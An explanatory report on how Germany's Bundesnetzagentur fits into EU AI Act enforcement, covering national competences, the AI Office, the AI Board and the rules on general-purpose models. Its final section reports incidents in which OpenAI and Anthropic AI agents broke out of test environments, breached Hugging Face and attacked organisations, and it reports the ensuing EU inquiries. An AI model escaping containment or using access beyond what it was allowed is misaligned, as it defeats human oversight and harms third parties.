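# The Bundesnetzagentur's relations with the EU AI Office and the European AI Board

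## Who supervises what under the AI Act in Brussels and in Germany

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, regulates the country's electricity, gas, telecommunications, postal and railway markets. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been Germany's main market surveillance authority for artificial intelligence. It can check AI systems on the German market and order companies to correct or withdraw them. The rules it enforces are in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Enforcement of the Act is split between the European Commission and authorities in the member states, so the agency has to work with two bodies in Brussels: the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), where the member states are represented.

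### Systems and models

Most of the AI Act is product regulation. A company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name (the "provider") must first meet the Act's requirements, much as the maker of a lift or a toy must, and public authorities check afterwards. The memorandum to the German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), places the Act within the EU's general system of market surveillance for goods. It describes inspectors cooperating with customs and online platforms, buying products anonymously, and examining them with test software or in laboratories.

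A provider's duties depend on how risky its system is. The Act bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on some systems, such as those that generate synthetic images or text. The heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure or policing. Organisations that use a system in their own work, called "deployers", also have duties, but fewer.

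General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly, so the Act gives them separate rules. An AI system is the finished software or product that people use. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is a component that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. If a recruitment firm licenses a large language model and adds an interface, instructions and a database to rank job applicants, the ranking tool is an AI system, and its purpose makes it high-risk. The language model inside the tool is still classed as a model, regardless of how the firm uses it.

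Powers are divided along that line: the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. In the example, the Bundesnetzagentur would examine the ranking tool and the AI Office would examine the model. Likewise, § 1 of the German implementing act applies to AI systems and does not mention models. The one large exception is that the AI Office also supervises certain systems, chiefly those whose model was developed by the same provider or another company in its group.

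### The bodies in Brussels

The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not a separate EU agency. It investigates and enforces, and it has the powers of a market surveillance authority for the systems within its competence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, added a sentence to the Act saying that the Office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The annual budget therefore still sets the amount.

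The AI Board consists of one representative per member state. It advises the Commission and the member states and helps national authorities to coordinate, but it cannot investigate a company, fine one or order a product off the market. It exerts influence through the Commission's decisions. For instance, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion before judging whether an industry code of practice is adequate, and must involve the Board when it writes guidelines on the Act. The Board also adopts its own recommendations on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to work with AI.

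The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, advises and supports the AI Office. National authorities may also call on these experts, possibly for a fee. The advisory forum, which includes companies, civil society and academics, advises the Board and the Commission.

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Notifying authorities approve the testing organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for EU bodies, the other member states and the public. In Germany, this is the Bundesnetzagentur.

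### How Germany divides supervision

Germany named its authorities in the KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz (KI-MIG). This law is the first article of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. Under § 2, the Bundesnetzagentur is the competent market surveillance authority, subject to exceptions that the law sets out at length.

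Authorities that supervise products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, also supervise the AI in those products. The Bundesnetzagentur is one of these authorities because it supervises radio equipment. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B of the annex. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section, and the AI requirements for machinery are to be included in the machinery rules instead.

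BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, is responsible for AI systems directly connected with regulated financial activity. The law lists 25 kinds of institution, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset service providers and pension funds. BaFin keeps this task even for large banks that the European Central Bank ordinarily supervises. BaFin would supervise a bank's credit-scoring software, but the same bank's software for screening job applicants has no direct link to lending and would, on the wording of § 2, fall to the Bundesnetzagentur.

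The 16 federal states decide which authorities supervise their public bodies, including municipalities, when these provide or use AI systems. State authorities also supervise media companies, but only for AI that serves journalism or advertising. The international broadcaster Deutsche Welle has its own supervisory arrangements. If a private company sells, for example, exam-grading software to a municipal school and a private college, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the seller and the college, while a state authority would supervise the school's use of the software. The states can avoid this split by delegating their powers to the agency, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) pointed out on the day the law took effect.

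Unusually, the Bundesnetzagentur may use its enforcement powers against the tax-administration systems of federal tax authorities only if the Federal Ministry of Finance agrees. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if the deadline passes without agreement, responsibility for the case moves to the ministry, which is the tax authorities' superior.

In March 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of parliament that represents the states, asked the Bundestag to delete the paragraph on product authorities so that the Bundesnetzagentur would take over their areas too. It complained that the bill encouraged duplicate structures at federal and state level. The government had also wanted to avoid duplication, but it gave this as a reason to keep the product authorities, so that a manufacturer that already deals with one authority for its medical device would not have to deal with a second for the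 software inside it. Both arguments have force, depending on whether one counts the authorities in the country or those each company has to deal with. The Bundestag kept the government's model.

The Bundesregierung also considered a single authority for all AI systems, if necessary through a treaty between the federation and the states, but rejected it mainly for lack of time. The EU deadline had already passed when the bill reached parliament, which weakens that reason.

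Existing product authorities are the notifying authorities for their products. For biometric systems, the notifying authority is the one that Germany names under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Until Germany names it, the Federal Office for Information Security fills the role. The bill's memorandum describes the Bundesnetzagentur as the fallback notifying authority, but § 3 of the KI-MIG contains no such fallback.

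### The independent chamber

For some of the most sensitive uses of AI, the AI Act requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority. Germany has created one inside the Bundesnetzagentur, the KI-Marktüberwachungskammer (AI market surveillance chamber). It covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, justice, and democratic processes, including biometric systems used in these fields.

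The chamber consists of the agency's president, who presides, and its two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority and may neither seek nor accept instructions. While working for the chamber, agency staff answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag each year.

The chamber's remit is narrower than the list of subjects suggests. Policing in Germany is largely a matter for the states, and the rule on state bodies takes precedence over the chamber's remit. A facial recognition system would therefore come before the chamber if the federal police used it, but not if a state police force did. The chamber also may not review whether the police met the legal conditions for using such a system in an individual case, and it cannot fine a public authority, because § 17 excludes any fines against public bodies.

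The Bundesregierung gave three reasons against the obvious alternative, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. Split responsibilities would leave companies and authorities unsure whom to approach. Data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, so they might interpret the Act differently. Several authorities would also compete for scarce AI specialists. The government modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers that already decide cases at the Bundesnetzagentur.

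The second reason could also support the opposite conclusion, because a supervisor of police software should arguably be concerned with fundamental rights. The structure is also odd, because the three people who must be wholly independent as members of the chamber also run an agency whose AI work is subject to oversight by the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). The law protects the chamber's decisions from instructions, but it does not assign the two roles to different people.

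### The coordination centre

Under § 5, a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for keeping the many authorities' interpretations of the regulation consistent. On request, it lends expertise to other authorities in complex cases. It also coordinates their cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. It must involve business, trade unions, civil society, researchers and the states, and it provides training material and recommendations for inspections.

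The centre has no power to instruct anyone, so if BaFin or a state media authority reads a provision differently, the centre can only try to persuade it. The main forum would be a federal-state committee on artificial intelligence, made up of the market surveillance authorities and the future authority under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Bundestag's digital affairs committee added this body to the bill in June 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). Under the bill, the centre may set up the federal-state committee but does not have to.

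### A late law and an estimate of 43 posts

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. The government sent its bill to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026. In the covering letter, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it especially urgent because the Commission might open infringement proceedings and because companies needed to know who their supervisor was. The digital affairs committee recommended an amended version on 10 June, with the governing CDU/CSU and SPD in favour, the AfD and the Greens against, and the Left abstaining. The law is dated 22 July 2026, appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July and took effect the next day, almost a year after the deadline.

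The committee also added a requirement that the government evaluate how the authorities are working together. The first evaluation is due within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by the end of January 2028, and a fuller one within three years.

In its bill, the Bundesregierung estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts for its new tasks, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support functions such as personnel and IT. It put the total cost to the agency at about €13.5 million a year until 2028. The posts depend on the federal budget. The specialists would handle market surveillance, complaints, the coordination centre and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new systems. The government expected them to need outside experts as well, since in-house staff often lack deep knowledge of particular areas of AI. A further five posts would go to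 the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), through which German authorities notify other countries of unsafe or non-compliant systems.

### Which duties apply now

Other member states were late too. The EU legislators postponed the rules on high-risk systems in the amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in setting up national authorities and missing technical standards. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, two days before the KI-MIG did. The timetable is now as follows.

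| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
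| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems with a purpose listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems linked to products under Annex I |

Some transition periods apply in addition to these dates. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. The Commission has issued guidelines to help with the transparency duties, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. High-risk systems already on sale when the new requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

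For now, the Bundesnetzagentur has the bans and the transparency duties to enforce, and most of its future work will not begin for a year or more. The independent chamber is affected even more, because its remit consists entirely of high-risk systems under Annex III, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The chamber's first report to the Bundestag, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027, eight months before those provisions apply.

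## Who speaks for Germany on the AI Board and to the AI Office

The Bundesnetzagentur receives the AI Office's letters to Germany because it is the country's single point of contact. That does not make it Germany's representative on the AI Board. The contact point, the seat on the Board and the places in the Board's sub-groups are separate roles that different German bodies can fill. The table shows where some typical matters go under the rules.

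| Matter | Who acts for Germany |
|---|---|
| A vote on the AI Board | The representative designated by Germany, or that person's alternate |
| An exchange among inspectors about how to test chatbots | The Bundesnetzagentur, in the Board's sub-group for market surveillance |
| A question from the AI Office about a bank's credit-scoring system | The Bundesnetzagentur receives it and BaFin deals with it |
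| The report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff | BMDS |
| A notice to other countries about a non-compliant AI system | The responsible authority, through BAuA |

### Germany's seat on the Board

Each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 65* page, the representative must have the powers at home to contribute actively to the Board's work and must be able to promote consistency and coordination among the national authorities, for instance by collecting information from them. The representative is also the country's "single contact point" for the Board and, where appropriate, for stakeholders.

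This last condition is confusing because the Act uses almost the same term for something else. The contact point in Article 65 is a person who deals with the Board, whereas the single point of contact in Article 70 is an authority. § 6 of the KI-MIG gives the Bundesnetzagentur the Article 70 role and does not mention the Board.

The Act leaves open whether the representative should come from a ministry or a regulator. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says that representatives "may be any persons belonging to public entities" with the relevant competences and powers, in order to give member states flexibility (text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

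Under the Board's rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024), members are "high-level representatives", and each country may appoint one alternate to attend and vote in the member's place. The rules do not require the two to come from the same institution, so Germany could pair a ministry official with someone from the Bundesnetzagentur, although it would still have only one vote. The Board can also invite other national authorities when a subject concerns them, which would let the agency attend without voting.

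The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, 18 out of 27, and those rules set how the Board votes on other matters. In practice, the Board seems to vote rarely. At its meeting on 24 March 2025, it took its formal decisions by consensus, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

The AI Office attends Board meetings without a vote, but as the Board's secretariat it convenes them at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Office is a department of the Commission, which the Board's main task is to advise. Because the Board works by consensus, the secretariat role probably gives the Office more influence than a vote would.

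One of the national representatives chairs the Board. So far the chair has rotated among the member states, with Poland holding it in March 2025 and Cyprus in June 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that plans for an elected chair had stalled by November 2025.

Article 66 lists the Board's tasks. According to the European Commission, they include coordination, sharing expertise, advising on guidelines and on the secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under the Act, and advising member states on innovation policy and international AI partnerships. The Board has confirmed that two codes of practice are adequate, one for general-purpose models in August 2025 and one for marking AI-generated content in July 2026. It has also endorsed a set of answers on how the AI Act fits together with the rules on medical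 devices.

### Who has attended for Germany

The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's first meeting, on 10 September 2024, shows that Germany sent the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, which then led on the AI Act, and its permanent representation, the country's diplomatic mission to the EU. Most other countries also sent ministries, but Spain sent its AI supervision agency and its permanent representation. Denmark, Italy, Portugal and Romania sent government agencies and no ministry, and Austria's entry lists the University of Graz first.

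The list shows that a supervisory authority could take part from the start, but it names institutions without their roles, so it does not identify who held each country's vote. The Bundesnetzagentur's absence is also weak evidence about the present, since Germany had not yet given the agency any powers under the Act.

Later records are less detailed, and the minutes of the March 2025 meeting identify Germany only as "DE". At that meeting, the members agreed that the minutes would record a country's position only if its representative expressly asked for this while speaking. Even a full set of minutes might therefore not show what Germany had argued.

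BMDS, founded in May 2025, took over responsibility for the AI Act from the economics ministry, and at least one senior official moved too. *Status Update*, an undated presentation on the German plans, lists Graß as head of the economics ministry's AI division. The May 2026 organisational chart of BMDS lists Graß as head of the AI division there (BMDS, 2026). Germany's seat on the Board probably also moved to BMDS, but the chart does not mention it.

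No available list or minutes name the German representative since BMDS took over, and none shows the Bundesnetzagentur attending a Board meeting. The European Commission lists the ninth and tenth meetings for 17 September and 18 November 2026, both after the KI-MIG took effect, but the latest meeting with an available report of its outcome is the eighth, in June 2026. The question of who should represent Germany will come up again soon anyway, because the representative's three-year term ends in 2027 at the latest if Germany made the designation in time for the first meeting.

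### The sub-groups and the ADCO

Much of the detailed work takes place in sub-groups, whose members need not sit on the Board. Graß listed ten, covering subjects such as general-purpose AI, high-risk systems, prohibitions, standards, law enforcement and financial services. The AI Office asks the member states for nominations and specifies what kind of official it wants.

*Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (Sioli, 2025) asked each country for one technical-level representative and one substitute from the relevant ministries, with expertise in Article 50. The Commission was about to draw up guidelines and a code of practice on that article. The Bundesnetzagentur now enforces Article 50 in Germany, so it has to apply this guidance, although the invitation gave ministries, not regulators, a formal place in the sub-group.

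Article 65 of the AI Act makes the Board's sub-group for market surveillance permanent and also has it serve as the Act's administrative cooperation group (ADCO). EU product law already uses ADCOs to let the national authorities for a type of product compare their practice and plan joint inspections.

The AI Office set out the composition of the new ADCO in a letter of 28 July 2025, the European Commission's *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (2025). It asked for one technical-level representative from each country's single point of contact, plus a substitute. It also reminded member states that ADCO meetings are "intended only for representatives of market surveillance authorities and the Commission". BMDS is not a market surveillance authority, so under these terms Germany's seat belongs to the Bundesnetzagentur.

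BaFin, the product authorities and the state authorities also carry out market surveillance, but the letter did not offer them places of their own. If the ADCO discussed how to inspect AI in medical devices, for example, the Bundesnetzagentur would be speaking about a field that other German authorities inspect. It would have to collect their views beforehand, presumably through its coordination centre.

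Nominations were due by 15 September 2025, when Germany still had no designated authority. The letter advised such countries to nominate someone provisionally from the prospective authority. For Germany, this was almost certainly the Bundesnetzagentur, which the presentation by Graß already showed as the planned single point of contact. Many other countries also lacked a designated authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026, so the ADCO probably started with many provisional members.

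The AI Office planned the first meeting for early autumn 2025. Little is public about what the group has done since. In June 2026 the full Board was still discussing progress in setting up national market surveillance authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Bundesnetzagentur's claim to the place is clear from the letter, but no available document names the German member of the ADCO or describes a contribution by the agency.

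### What the contact point does

The contact point is much better defined, because § 6 of the KI-MIG sets out its work in detail. Part of that work is keeping a directory of market surveillance and notifying authorities. Each authority must tell the Bundesnetzagentur its tasks and give it an electronic address, a contact person and a deputy. The agency publishes the addresses and informs the Commission of the authorities' names and tasks. Supervision is spread across federal and state authorities, so a regulator in another country would otherwise struggle to find the right one.

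The agency also receives submissions from the AI Office, the public and counterparts in other member states and EU institutions, and forwards them to the competent German body. If the AI Office asked about software that a German city uses to allocate school places, for example, the Bundesnetzagentur would pass the question to the authority responsible under the law of the city's federal state. § 6 does not allow it to decide the matter itself or to answer in the other authority's name.

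Complaints follow a separate procedure under § 8, which also makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central complaints office and requires it to tell complainants which authority has received their case. § 6 contains no equivalent duty for other submissions.

In the other direction, German authorities meet their reporting duties under the AI Act through the agency. They send it the necessary documents electronically, using forms that it provides. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt makes two exceptions:

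- BaFin may report directly to other member states and EU institutions, but only where legal reasons prevent it from going through the contact point. The provision does not say what these reasons might be. Professional secrecy in financial supervision is the most obvious candidate.
- BMDS is responsible for the report under Article 70(6), which tells the Commission whether the national authorities have adequate money and staff.

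The exception for BMDS is awkward because, under the government's bill, the agency's extra costs come out of the BMDS budget. The ministry therefore reports to Brussels on whether the money it provides is enough, and § 6 gives the agency no way to add its own assessment.

The Bundesregierung estimated in the bill that the contact point would cost €156,632 and take 2,800 working hours a year. That is less than two full-time posts, out of the 43 it thought the agency would need. That staffing fits an office that keeps a directory and passes on correspondence, but it would hardly cover preparing German positions for the Board.

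### A ministry or a regulator in the seat

Public debate in Germany has focused on the agency's independence rather than the Board seat. The conditions in Article 65 can still be used to compare the two candidates.

The political side of the Board's work counts in favour of BMDS. In March 2025 Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, presented plans for a new AI strategy to the Board. In June 2026 the Commission presented proposals on technological sovereignty, including a Cloud and AI Development Act. A ministry has a mandate to speak for the German government on industrial policy and future legislation, which a market surveillance authority lacks.

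BMDS also exercises *Fachaufsicht* over the agency's AI work. Under German administrative law, this supervision covers the substance of decisions as well as their legality, and normally includes the power to give instructions. BMDS can therefore make sure that the agency and the German representative in Brussels do not contradict each other, but it has no comparable authority over BaFin or the states.

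The Bundesnetzagentur comes closer to meeting the condition on coordination because it runs the coordination centre and the other authorities' reports pass through it. As its caseload grows, it will also know more than a ministry about how the rules work in practice. In March 2025, several Board members stressed the central role of the future authorities in helping companies comply and the need to interpret the Act uniformly.

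Statements to the Bundestag in March 2026 touched on these strengths. Kilian (2026), writing from a business perspective, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur because effective enforcement needs a uniform standard of supervision. Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, listed participation in EU-wide bodies among the agency's new tasks. Neither point is an argument for giving the agency the seat.

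Articles 65 and 70 allow a ministry to hold a country's seat on the Board. Article 70 requires national competent authorities to exercise their powers independently and without bias, but a country's representative on the Board does not exercise those powers. Article 65 requires only that the Board as a whole operate objectively and impartially.

The AI division of BMDS belongs to a directorate called "Economy, Data and AI", and another division is responsible for AI in the federal administration. The ministry therefore has an interest in both promoting and using AI, which could affect how strict it wants the Commission's guidelines to be. The risk is moderate because the Board only advises. On the available evidence, the most sensible arrangement would be a ministry representative with an alternate from the Bundesnetzagentur, but there is no record of whom, if anyone, Germany has appointed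 as alternate.

### The dispute over the agency's independence

Critics mainly objected to the independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. Sombetzki submitted the fullest criticism on behalf of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. She observed that the bill declared the chamber completely independent without explaining how it would ensure this. The chamber consists of the president and vice-president. An advisory council proposes candidates for these posts, but the federal government has the final say.

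Sombetzki contrasted this with the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, whom the Bundestag elects directly and who has a separate section in the federal budget. She also doubted that all three members of the chamber would have the necessary expertise, since one vice-president was responsible only for energy. German law does require the head of the agency's coordinating office for digital services to have relevant qualifications and experience.

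In its reasons for the chamber, the government explained why it placed the task at the Bundesnetzagentur. It did not address the objection about appointments there, and does not appear to have replied to it directly. The Bundestag then passed § 4, the provision on the chamber, almost word for word as the government had drafted it, without changing the appointment procedure or adding a requirement of expertise.

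The objection has some force, because the ban on instructions does not remove the influence that comes with choosing the members. But Sombetzki did not cite a case of interference, and the chamber has had little chance to show how it will behave, because the rules it is to enforce do not apply until December 2027.

The ministry supervises most of the agency's AI work, which would ordinarily include what its staff say in the ADCO, but the chamber is exempt from that supervision. §§ 4 to 6 of the KI-MIG do not specify who presents the chamber's view if the Board or the ADCO discusses facial recognition at borders, or whether a ministry official representing Germany has to take account of that view.

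## General-purpose AI models and the systems built on them

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, so no German authority can enforce them against the companies that develop these models. The Bundesnetzagentur could not open a case against a developer itself, even if it had strong evidence and the AI Office chose not to act.

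German law is consistent with this. Under § 17 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, German authorities may impose the fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. The fines for model providers are in Article 101, which § 17 does not mention.

### Powers over models

The Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm, such as from cyberattacks or loss of human control.

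An investigation would normally start with a request for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access through a programming interface or to the source code for this purpose. Article 93 then allows the Commission to require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

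The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. Germany can comment at that point through its representative on the Board, probably a BMDS official.

### When the AI Office also supervises the system

Many developers of AI models also sell systems built on them. OpenAI, for example, develops the GPT models and offers ChatGPT, which uses them. Article 75 therefore puts some systems under the AI Office's supervision too, and the Digital Omnibus widened that group considerably. The table compares the 2024 wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 75*, with the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

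| Point | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office's role | Power to "monitor and supervise" | Exclusive competence |
| Same provider for model and system | Included | Included |
| Different providers in the same corporate group | Not mentioned | Included |
| Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | Not mentioned | Included, whoever developed the model |
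| Exceptions for national authorities | None | Annex I products, critical infrastructure, justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions |
| Deadline for answering a national authority that asks the Office to act | None | Four months |

The Commission designates platforms and search engines as very large under the Digital Services Act if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The exceptions in the table apply only to systems that come under the AI Office because the same company or group developed both the model and the system, not to systems on these platforms and search engines.

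The exception for critical infrastructure matters most to the Bundesnetzagentur. If a model developer sold a safety system for electricity grids, the agency would supervise that system. The medical device authority would still supervise AI in medical devices, and BaFin would still supervise a bank's credit-scoring system, even if the bank had developed the model itself.

For police software, the exception covers only systems "provided by law enforcement authorities". Under this wording, if the federal police bought evidence-evaluation software from a company that had also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the company, and the independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the police as deployer.

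The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

The Office has some powers over the systems it supervises that a market surveillance authority does not have. It can make a company's commitments binding and close the case. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

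### Reasons for and against centralising

The EU legislators justified the change in the recitals to the Omnibus by citing the need for coherence and the reach of the systems concerned. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the cause may lie in the model, in the instructions that the developer added, or in both, and an authority that can examine only the chatbot may never find out which. The 2024 wording also left it unclear whether national authorities could investigate the same product alongside the AI Office. The legislators added that the Commission already supervises large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

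One objection is that national authorities know their sectors better than the AI Office does. The legislators partly accepted this, so they made exceptions for products, infrastructure and finance. Another concern is that the Office may have too few staff to cover the whole EU. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in mid-2026.

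Independence is also a problem, because the Commission both promotes and supervises the European AI industry. If a model developer sells a system for police or border control, the AI Office supervises the developer without the safeguards that the Act requires of national authorities in these fields.

Centralising supervision makes the most sense for general chatbots, which are largely the same product in every member state. The case is weaker for specialised tools such as recruitment software, where the tool's design and how employers use it may matter more than the underlying model.

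### How the authorities have to help each other

The Omnibus left two older forms of cooperation in Article 75 unchanged. The first concerns general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as an office assistant that can also rank job applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. This duty matters mainly for systems outside the Office's exclusive competence.

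The other concerns cases where a national authority cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model. Under Article 75(3), reproduced in *Article 75.3* on myctrl.tools, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has already made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information. The Office must reply without delay and within 30 days at most, but it decides which information is relevant, so the authority may receive less than it asked for.

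Neither procedure is of much practical use yet, because both depend on the high-risk rules, which are not in application. In a case about the transparency duties, the Bundesnetzagentur could not rely on the 30-day deadline.

National authorities must also help the AI Office with the systems it supervises. If a company in Munich obstructed an inspection by the Office, the competent German authority would have to assist, calling the police if necessary. Where German law requires a court order, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can also ask a German authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf.

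In return, the Office informs national authorities about its work, but it sends a copy of each information request about a system only to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Many large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority would often receive the copy even if most of the affected users were German.

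### Two versions of the same recruitment tool

Suppose a German company sells software that uses another firm's language model to rank job applicants. In 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, an applicant complains that the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

The Bundesnetzagentur would investigate the German company. § 11 of the KI-MIG gives the agency the powers of EU market surveillance law, so it could demand documents, enter business premises during working hours and examine the software remotely through a programming interface. It could order the company to correct the software, stop selling it or recall it, and it could impose a fine. It could not order the other firm to retrain the model, but it could keep the software off the German market until the company solved the problem, for instance by switching to a different model.

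The agency would probably ask the German company for the model documentation first, since Article 53 requires model developers to give some information to firms that build on their models. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation and provide it to national authorities on request. If the developer refused, the Bundesnetzagentur could not force it to comply and would have to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which could compel the developer to hand over the documentation.

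If the model's developer sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would investigate the developer, because recruitment is not among the exceptions in Article 75. The Office could obtain the documentation for both the tool and the model. The Bundesnetzagentur could not order the developer to correct or withdraw the tool, but the Office would have to notify the agency first if it planned to take the tool off the German market.

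The Bundesnetzagentur would still supervise private German employers that used the tool, unless they belonged to the developer's group. It could order an employer to stop using the rankings or to have trained staff review them. It might therefore be able to stop individual employers from using a tool that remained on sale across the EU.

The responsible authority could change again if the German company's tool became part of LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. The AI Office would then supervise the tool even though the German company had not developed the model.

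### Influence without the power to decide

Job applicants will rarely know who developed the model behind a recruitment tool, so some complaints will reach the wrong authority. The complaints procedure in § 8 of the KI-MIG does not expressly provide for forwarding them to the AI Office, but applicants can use the Office's online complaint tool for systems the Office supervises. Companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel for reporting the model's developer.

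Besides forwarding complaints, the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the AI Office to examine a system that the Office supervises, a power the new Article 75(2a) gives national authorities. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act. It must give reasons for any refusal, and if it opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome.

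These requests go through the single point of contact, so BaFin, for example, would have to send its own through the Bundesnetzagentur. § 6 of the KI-MIG does not specify whether the Bundesnetzagentur may hold back a request it considers weak.

Article 88 allows national authorities to ask the Commission to use its powers over AI models where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work, but it sets no deadline for an answer. The Bundesnetzagentur is therefore better placed to demand a reply about a developer's chatbot than about the model inside it.

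Expert evidence could make either kind of request more persuasive. § 2(9) of the KI-MIG allows most German market surveillance authorities to call on experts from the scientific panel, but omits the state media authorities. The panel has 60 members and focuses on general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Under the panel's rules, however, the AI Office handles national requests for the panel's support, which must be necessary and proportionate. The Bundesnetzagentur may therefore need the Office's help to get advice it hopes will persuade the Office to act. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model's systemic risks, but the Bundesnetzagentur cannot require it to.

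### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The first major test of the AI Office's powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

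Both companies are based in the United States, but the AI Act also covers providers from outside the EU that place models on the EU market. If a company failed to manage the risks of its model, the AI Office would be responsible under Article 88. If the agent counted as an AI system, the AI Office would also be responsible under Article 75, because the same company developed the agent and the model.

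The Commission began with information requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported requests in early September, when the Commission had not named the recipients. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation.

Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The scientific panel discussed loss-of-control incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's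 *AI Scientific Panel* page.

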